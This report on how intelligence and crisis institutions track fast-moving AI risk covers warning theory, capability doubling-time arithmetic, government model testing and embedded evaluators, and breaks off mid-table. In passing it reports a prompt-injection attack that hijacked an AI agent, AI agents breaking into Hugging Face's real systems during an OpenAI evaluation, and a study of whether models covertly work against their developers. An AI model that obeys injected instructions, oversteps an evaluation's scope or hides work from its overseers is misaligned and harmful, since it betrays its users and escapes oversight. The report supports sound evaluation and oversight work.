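# How intelligence and crisis institutions cope with fast-moving technological risk

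## What these institutions do and why speed is a problem for them

Governments keep standing bodies to anticipate danger and respond to it, including intelligence agencies, disease surveillance offices, risk-assessment units, crisis committees and emergency services. Most of them took their present shape from threats that build up over years, such as a rival state's weapons programme or a terrorist network. Artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the engineering of genetic material and living organisms, develop faster than that, and largely outside government. A danger may change a great deal between the first sign of it and the day a government measure takes effect, so even a correct warning can lead to an outdated measure.

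### Five steps from a sign to a response

The work has five steps. Someone notices a sign of danger, someone warns the people in charge, analysts assess how likely and serious the risk is, someone with authority decides what to do, and other organisations carry out the response. The steps overlap in practice, but different bodies are responsible for them, and each adds delay.

Intelligence agencies, national cyber security centres and the public health bodies that run biosurveillance (the continuous collection of health and environmental data to detect outbreaks early) are responsible for noticing emerging dangers. Since 2023, some governments have added AI security institutes, which test advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and it studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according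 to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Institutions that watch for dangers do better if they choose indicators in advance, which are observable signs that a danger is getting closer.

The people who compile intelligence for leaders are usually also responsible for warning them. In Britain this is the Joint Intelligence Committee, and in the United States it is the Director of National Intelligence, whose office issues a yearly threat assessment. Professionals use the term "strategic warning" for telling decision-makers about a coming danger early enough for them to act on it, so an accurate report that comes too late does not count.

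Risk assessment is slower. In Britain, the Cabinet Office compares dangers as different as floods and cyberattacks in a national register that covers the next two to five years. Ministers or a president make the decisions. In a British emergency, this role falls to COBR, which consists of the central crisis committee and the Cabinet Office staff who support it. The response then passes to the lead government department, which is the ministry responsible for that risk, and from there to regulators, police forces, hospitals and private companies.

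In one recent case, a warning sign has to pass through at least three kinds of organisation before any network becomes safer. AISI measures how quickly AI models are getting better at breaking into computer systems. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it does this to help governments prepare. It then works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to businesses. The businesses, which may never have heard of AISI, still have to act on the advice.

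Response is the weakest stage in how institutions handle AI risk. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, points out that governments have playbooks for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure but almost nothing comparable for AI. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but "reporting is not response", and the United States has no federal plan for what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

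The decision cycle is the time from the first sign of a risk to an action in force. It is the sum of the delays at all five steps, so a very slow legislature makes the whole cycle slow even when monitoring is very fast.

### Weapons that took years and secrets that states kept

The older intelligence and crisis institutions rest on two assumptions. The first is that threats develop slowly. A state that wanted a nuclear weapon or a new missile had to build reactors, enrichment plants or test ranges, which took years, so an analyst who was six months late had usually lost little. The second is that the important facts are secrets held by a hostile government, and that the main difficulty is getting them.

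A 2019 essay from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example of US intelligence working well, because photographs from U-2 spy planes gave President Kennedy the evidence and the time to get Soviet nuclear weapons out of Cuba without a war. For decades afterwards the United States and Russia dominated space with a few satellites, each the size of a bus and costing billions. The political scientist Amy Zegart, in Stanford HAI's *The Moment of Reckoning* (2021), describes intelligence in that period as a superpower contest. After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies reorganised to find terrorists, with considerable success, and became in her words "hardwired to fight terrorism".

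New technology fitted neither pattern, and according to the Hoover essay, the agencies were slow to adjust. The word "cyber" did not appear in the US intelligence community's 2007 threat assessment. In the 2009 assessment it appeared on page 38 of 45, below a passage on drug trafficking in West Africa. By 2012 the Secretary of Defense was warning of a "cyber–Pearl Harbor". The slow response to Russia's social media campaign against American voters is harder to excuse. The campaign may have begun as early as 2012 and was well under way by 2014, yet the agencies took at least two years to realise that Russia was doing in the United States what they knew it did to its neighbours. The posts reached more than 120 million people, so secrecy can hardly explain the delay. The agencies had good legal reasons not to collect intelligence from American social media, and the essay argues that the CIA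 gave open sources second-class status.

Advocates of reform picked these two cases to make a point, and nobody has compared them with a count of the technologies that the agencies did spot in time. Still, the cases show that an organisation whose habits and budgets favour secrets can miss public information.

Much about AI is public, since companies publish research papers and test results, and outsiders can examine a model once it is on sale. The facts that bear most on what comes next are less accessible. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers for 11 weeks to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times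 as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The acceleration came from internal models, three of which finished training between July and October. The company had not released these models, so a ministry that studied only the products on sale would have missed them.

The public cannot fully check the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such visits by evaluators happen at the companies' discretion. Unlike Soviet secrets, secrets of this kind are held by companies subject to domestic law, so a government can get the information by statute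 or agreement, without spies, if it has the powers and knows what to ask for.

Synthetic biology presents a similar problem. Databases hold the genetic sequences of many viruses, journals publish laboratory methods, and companies that make DNA to order know who has bought which fragments. Some of the skill needed to turn a published method into a working experiment is also becoming easier to obtain. AISI found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus when they used AI models as when they had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Someone with a feasible protocol is still some way from making a virus, but satellite images would not show that they had written one.

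### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a government that had all the information that exists would face a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, governments can steer it easily, because few people depend on it and its design can still change. But at that stage nobody knows its effects well enough to say how it should be steered. By the time the effects are plain, factories, jobs, laws and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early royal commission on the motor car, whose members thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. They could not have foreseen the car's effects on cities with enough confidence to justify controls.

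He advised preferring choices that later governments can reverse, since early ignorance is unavoidable. That advice works less well when a step is irreversible from the start. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, nor can someone who publishes the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus.

Testing before release eases the dilemma somewhat, because it provides knowledge while the technology is still easy to control. The British government says in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI's purpose is to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". But tests show what a model can do, while the effects that concerned Collingridge come from what people do with it. AISI acknowledges that its cyber results do not show how the same capabilities would perform against defended, real-world systems.

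A fast-growing technology makes the dilemma worse because officials have less time to learn about it, and what they learn goes out of date sooner.

### How much changes during one decision

For a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate, a little arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Call the doubling time d, in months, and the decision cycle T, also in months. The cycle then contains T/d doublings, and during it the quantity grows by a factor of

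2^(T/d).

If the doubling time d is four months, a 120-day review, the term given to one US task force, spans about one doubling. An annual report spans three, so the quantity is eight times as large when the next edition appears. A two-year cycle spans six, so the quantity grows 64-fold. Growth depends on the total delay, so saving four months at any step, whether in testing or approval, halves the growth factor that officials have to catch up with. To act before the quantity doubles, a government needs to complete the whole cycle in less than d.

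The four-month figure comes from measurements of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks at which the model should succeed half the time, not the time the model itself takes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, against seven on the earlier trend. The company's examples are a model from early 2025 that managed tasks of about an hour and a half and one from early 2026 that managed tasks of 12 hours, an eightfold increase in a year. On the same trend, by the time an office published an annual report it had begun in early 2026, models would manage tasks of 96 hours, more than two working weeks each.

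Other estimates of d differ, partly because they start at different dates. METR (2026) revised its task collection in January and obtained doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. AISI reanalysed METR's software data at a stricter success rate of 80 per cent and got 4.2 months since late 2024. For its own cyber tasks, also at 80 per cent, AISI had estimated eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The table applies the formula to each value.

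| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 120 days | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.5 times | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.9 | 6.9 | 48 |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 2.5 | 17 | 295 |
| Anthropic, general statement | about 4 months | 2.0 | 8 | 64 |
| AISI, from METR's data | 4.2 months | 1.9 | 7.2 | 53 |
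| AISI, cyber, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.8 | 5.9 | 34 |
| AISI, cyber, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |

For a 120-day review, the dispute over the doubling time d hardly matters, since every estimate gives growth by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.5. Over two years, the estimates range from 8 to 295. Slow institutions therefore face more change while they deliberate and are far less able to say how much. Over a five-year cycle, a four-month doubling time gives a factor of nearly 33,000, which is better read as a sign that nobody can extrapolate that far. AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

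AISI has had the same problem on a small scale. Its estimate of the cyber doubling time fell by almost half within three months. By the time it published the new figure in May, two further models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had already exceeded the trend it implied.

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, but the evidence for how long they take people is the weakest. METR's collection has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them; the other times are estimates. AISI has six tasks of that length. METR's change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by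 less than 10 per cent in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is a single unreviewed post, and it could not rule out a bias from stronger human testers on harder tasks. If the result holds, the growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves, and the formula uses only the growth rate.

Successive doublings of AI time horizons may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Progress through this easier range probably explains some of the rapid growth of 2023 and 2024,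 but it cannot explain the growth since early 2025, when leading models were already beyond it.

More importantly, a time horizon measures capability on test tasks, not harm, and a model with eight times the horizon is not eight times as dangerous. It also overstates how much useful work models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used internal figures from two AI companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, 41 and 33 times shorter than an extrapolation from benchmarks would suggest. These estimates depend heavily on the 80 per cent threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeed on 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Performance on real work is therefore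 improving quickly too, though from a lower base and with many failures.

Models lag further behind on tasks that call for judgement. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on a new round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one test, models had to design evaluations that METR could use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

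### The objection that society changes slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would say that the arithmetic starts from the wrong quantity. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) classes AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies at a speed those societies largely set. In slides with the same title, Narayanan lays out the stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals start to use the products, and people and organisations adapt to them later. Benchmarks track the invention stage, and Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products". If harm, like benefit, arrives through widespread use, then institutions should watch the rate of adoption, and they have years to respond.

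Figures on American business support him. The share of firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If that growth were exponential, adoption would double about every 28 months. With d = 28, the formula gives growth of 1.8 times over a two-year decision cycle, compared with 64 times for capability. The survey is crude, since it counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that has reorganised around AI, and diffusion is much quicker in some places than in others. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62 per cent between September and October 2026. Still, the objection looks right for harms that depend on millions of people or thousands of employers changing what they do, such as job losses or a health service's reliance on faulty software. Slow adoption also eases Collingridge's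 dilemma, because a technology is still fairly easy to steer when few firms have built it into their work.

A forum reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a change can be gradual, even predictable, and still differ in kind from earlier ones. That may be true, but the objection mostly accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's point about time. The stronger answer to them is that some harms need hardly any adoption.

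Cyberattacks are the clearest example, because one user with one capable model may be enough to carry one out. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity within weeks of the start of Project Glasswing, a programme to find flaws in important software. In AISI's tests, a later version of the same model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. The test networks were small and undefended, and the model already had access when it started, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against a well-run bank. In July 2026, however, AI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as METR's investigators reported the following month. OpenAI was running the agents in a security evaluation, and no customer had adopted them.

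Narayanan and Kapoor respond to concerns about misuse by arguing that the main defences belong downstream, in the systems that attackers target, and that defenders can use the same tools. Project Glasswing was a defensive effort, but it ran into the slowness that their own theory describes. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, so a patch has to reach every organisation that runs the software, and each installs updates at its own speed.

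## How governments watch a technology that private firms build

Businesses can patch their software before an attack only if somebody warns them, and the warning has to start with whoever sees the danger first. The company that trained a new AI model is usually the first to see its dangers, as intelligence services usually were with surprise military attacks. The theory of warning grew out of military surprises, and much of it also applies to AI.

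### From a question to a warning that leaders believe

Strategic warning takes six steps. Officials choose a question, such as whether a rival is preparing to attack. They choose indicators by asking what the rival would have to do first and which of those actions an outsider could see. Collectors gather evidence on the indicators, and analysts judge what it means. Somebody then has to warn the decision-maker, who must believe the warning enough to act on it.

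Indicators differ in how much they prove, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds after the sign = odds before it × P(sign if the danger is real) / P(sign if it is not).

Suppose troops move to a border in 80 per cent of real preparations for war, and in 10 per cent of quiet months because of exercises. If analysts had put the chance of war at 5 per cent, seeing troops move should raise their estimate to about 30 per cent. Although the indicator is good, the alarm is still more likely to be false than true, which is one reason leaders hesitate to act on sound warnings.

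*Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, shows how hard it is to analyze intelligence. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, but the attack still came as a surprise. Wohlstetter used "signal" for evidence that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or misleading material around it. In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. In hindsight, this looked like preparation for a bombing raid, but at the time it was one of many Japanese requests about shipping in many ports. Many other signs pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia, which Japan also carried out. Wohlstetter concluded that the analysts had enough relevant material but far too much noise.

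The later steps went wrong too. On 27 November Washington warned its Pacific commanders that hostilities could begin at any moment. The army commander in Hawaii thought the main danger was sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb.

Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in "Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978) that intelligence failures will recur however good the collection is. He found that in the best-known cases, the worst mistakes came most often from the leaders who received intelligence, sometimes from analysts and seldom from collectors. The usual remedies create new problems. Analysts who warn more readily raise more false alarms, and leaders stop listening. An official devil's advocate becomes routine, and everyone ignores it. Betts therefore advised governments to expect some surprises and prepare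 to survive them.

Wohlstetter and Betts both studied failures, so their work cannot show how often the same habits produce a correct warning. Their cases also involve an enemy's intent to deceive, which a technology lacks, although the people who build it may have reasons to keep quiet.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

American officials were right to ask early how soon the Soviet Union could build nuclear weapons. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, told the Secretary of War that a capable country could catch up with the United States in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the atomic bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty, partly because he believed Britain and the United States had secured most of the world's good uranium ore.

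The first intelligence estimate, in October 1946, put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By the summer of 1948 the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable, and it repeated those dates in 1949. The Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August that year.

Five days later, a US weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust, and laboratories traced it to an atomic explosion in late August. On 20 September, CIA analysts still issued another memorandum with the same two dates. President Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days later.

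The earliest date was wrong by about ten months, and the most probable date by almost four years. The CIA had little intelligence to work with, since it had no agent inside the Soviet project and spy satellites did not yet exist. But there were some signs. In December 1946 an engineer reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany was making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. Pure calcium is useful for making uranium metal, so the report suggested a project on an industrial scale.

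The estimate failed mainly in the analysis. Analysts treated uranium ore as a main constraint and underestimated how much the Soviet Union could mine in its own territory and in eastern Europe. They also did not know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow. They can be excused for not knowing about a spy, but less easily for hardly changing the estimate's two dates for more than a year while evidence came in.

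The indicator that worked had been chosen in advance. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, pressed in 1947 for permanent monitoring of foreign nuclear tests, and the air force took on the job that September. Its aircraft could detect a bomb only after it had exploded. Even after they detected an explosion, Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, doubted that it had been a bomb, and Truman said in 1953, just after leaving office, that he was still not convinced.

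### Testing with the companies' consent

CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, points out that the US government helped to fund and develop earlier emerging technologies, so it had more insight into them than it has into advanced AI. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), depend on agreements with the companies for access to models, and AISI has no legal power to demand one.

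The agreements can give government testers extensive access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and tested its security again after release. CAISI found two new security flaws and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with a way to hijack the agent through the material it reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

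AISI concentrated on biological misuse. According to TMCnet, OpenAI gave it internal policy documents, versions of models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous requests. The two organisations met weekly, and AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In May 2026, AISI also announced work with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

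Governments can test AI models using classified data that companies are not allowed to see, so companies could not run these tests alone. CAISI and the US national laboratories have worked on such tests to judge whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

But the company decides which model the testers see and when. After publishing its results for Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of the same model. This version was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on networks. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the second, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had solved. As AISI points out, a model's capability can jump notably without a new release. An official who tested models only at launch would miss such a jump.

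Expertise is also scarce. In a 2021 brief for Stanford HAI, Amy Zegart urged the United States to make it easier for intelligence agencies to hire scientists and engineers. She also called for a new open-source intelligence agency where government and industry could try out AI tools together. CSET considers the Department of Homeland Security the natural lead for AI emergencies but says it still needs to build its knowledge of AI.

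Test results then have to reach people with the authority to act on them. AISI is part of Britain's science and technology ministry, so it can brief ministers directly. Its partner, the National Cyber Security Centre, belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. CAISI sits in the US Commerce Department, further from the intelligence agencies. In November 2024 the department set up a taskforce through which CAISI's predecessor shared testing work with the National Security Agency and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security.

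CSET proposes a more regular route for sensitive findings. Either CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, would receive them and pass them on. If an evaluator found that models had become much better at hacking, for example, Homeland Security would be told and could prepare defences. CSET sees a case for keeping some capabilities secret while officials work out a response, but acknowledges that secrecy would keep outside researchers from helping and could make other countries suspicious.

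### A cyber indicator that went out of date

AISI's cyber time horizon shows how quickly a well-made indicator can become outdated. AISI gives models self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. At a success rate of 80 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes of expert time.

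A minister who relied on AISI's November 2025 estimate that horizons double every eight months would have expected them to grow about 1.7 times by May 2026. AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months would have implied growth of 2.4 times over the same six months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

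The tasks had become too easy. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task so that results remain comparable over time. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so the suite cannot measure how well the newest models would do on a job lasting several days.

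Other evidence supports the general direction. AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used METR's method, so the two studies may share its weaknesses. Planners got a correct warning of rapid growth from the indicator, but they could not use it to work out how much time was left. AISI is now building harder tests, including networks with active defences.

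Written assessments go out of date in the same way. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, reviews the evidence on advanced AI and is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025. By October its writers had issued a shorter Key Update, because new training methods had improved performance in mathematics and programming and companies had strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse. A quantity that doubles every four months grows nearly fivefold between January and October. Bengio and two colleagues explained the decision to issue the update in an article that Transformer's *A deal not worth making* lists under the headline "AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track". A second update, on safeguards, followed in November, before the next annual edition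 in February 2026. The updates give ministers evidence sooner, but ministers still have to read them and act.

### The American offices that looked further ahead

Tests of current models provide little evidence about the next ten or twenty years. The United States had three offices for longer-range questions, and politicians closed or cut all of them.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members. The office had a budget of about $22 million a year when a new Republican majority withdrew its funding in 1995. The majority wanted to start its spending cuts with Congress itself. It also argued that other agencies could do the work and that the reports often came too late to inform votes. Defenders, including some Republicans, replied that Congress would lose advice independent of lobbyists and the executive branch. Congress never repealed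 the law that created the office, but it has not reopened the office. Since 2019, a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has done similar assessments.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared the long-term military prospects of the United States with those of its rivals. In the early 1990s it sponsored influential work on how precision weapons and computer networks would change war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025 and moved its staff to work that the Pentagon considered more urgent. Critics, notably the Republican senator Charles Grassley, had complained about how much it paid contractors for research. Opponents of the closure, such as the Democratic senator Jack Reed, said it would weaken long-term thinking about rivals such as China. Hegseth's order also asked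 for a plan to rebuild the office around his priorities.

The Strategic Futures Group served the Director of National Intelligence and wrote *Global Trends*, a public study published every four years. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, eliminated the group in August 2025 as part of a plan to cut her office by almost half. Her office said the draft of the next edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda opposed to the president's. Critics worried that analysts would avoid subjects a president disliked.

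Nobody can easily measure whether these offices were worth their cost. The 2017 edition of *Global Trends* contained a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced international travel. That was a good guess about the kind of danger, but it did little to prepare the country for COVID-19. Betts would expect this, since a warning only helps if its reader acts on it. Still, annual threat assessments and model tests cover only the near term, and closing the offices left fewer people whose job is to ask long-term questions.

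### Government monitoring of AI development

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments themselves track what AI systems can do, where research is heading, and how deployed systems affect people. Governments could then spot dangerous capabilities or harmful products sooner and depend less on what companies chose to tell them. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects, since much of the data was public.

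Governments have since built much of the monitoring proposed in 2021. AISI and CAISI measure capabilities far more closely than any government did then, and national surveys count the businesses that use AI. Governments measure harm less consistently and are still developing ways to learn about incidents. Public data also cannot show what a company does with a model before release, a weakness in the proposal that has grown since 2021, so METR had to work inside Anthropic to measure the company's progress.

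### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that an embedded evaluator can watch a model during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord with other AI developers. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

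Control over publication quickly became the main dispute. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach rivals, and one measure under discussion was to have company staff observe the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

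Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table sets out the main terms. Its sources are Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and, for OpenAI, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

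| Evaluator and company | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment | Six staff with office space and company hardware; no access to customer data or model architecture; publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions that it can publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Limited access; needs approval to publish |
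| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would catch it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
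| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to the September promise, but the terms OpenAI gives its assessors do not. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused.

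OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes. Thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and this matters more for a government that wants warning. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The pilots will still produce evidence that outsiders have never had.

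Financial ties to AI companies complicate evaluators' independence. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

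More access does not guarantee better judgement. METR and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or overconfident. Wohlstetter's analysts also struggled with too much material. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the test settings.

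How much a government gains from these arrangements depends on when it gets the information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. That is sensible for a security flaw, since early publication would help attackers. But a ministry that relies on the published report learns of the problem only after that period, and the key evidence may be redacted. CSET proposes a secure line to CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security so that employees can warn the government directly when a company breaks its commitments or threatens national security.

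## Forecasting tournaments and expert forecasts

Officials can learn about existing AI models from safety tests and employee warnings, but to plan for next year they also need forecasts and a record of whose past forecasts were right. Intelligence agencies seldom keep such a record. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence community does not systematically check the accuracy of its estimates.

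In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score these forecasts against what happened. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, the psychologists Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) present tournaments as a fair way to find out which people, teams or algorithms are most accurate, and on which topics.

### From a vague judgement to a pooled probability

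Analysts often write forecasts that are too vague to score. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) composed a typical passage, in which analysts "cannot rule out" that one armed group will confront another and add that widespread fighting could follow. Almost any outcome would be consistent with that passage. They then rewrote it as a question for forecasters, asking whether a clash between the two groups would kill at least 100 people within a week, including at least ten on each side, before 1 January 2014. They also defined who belonged to each group and specified which news reports would settle the question.

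A minister may want to know whether the country is sliding into civil war, but a precise forecasting question covers only one symptom of that. Organisers therefore break a broad policy question into several narrow ones, which RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls "decomposing". Each narrow question then works like an indicator with a probability attached.

Forecasters give a probability for each question and revise it as news arrives. The organisers combine the answers, most simply by averaging them. Better methods give more weight to people who have been accurate before, and then push the result away from 50 per cent. They do this because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. If several people who know different things each say 70 per cent, their combined evidence supports a higher figure. One formula for the adjustment, which Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts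 in strategic intelligence*, applied to Canadian forecasts, replaces a probability f with

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a).

Any value of *a* above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. With *a* = 2.2, a forecast of 70 per cent becomes 87 per cent. Organisers have to work out the right value from past questions, and it should be lower for a group whose members all read the same newspapers.

Prediction markets pool opinions through trading. Participants use money, or sometimes points, to buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the group's forecast.

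### How the Brier score works

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Here N is the number of events, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose Anna and Ben forecast three events for the coming year.

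| Event | Happened? | Anna's forecast | Squared error | Ben's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
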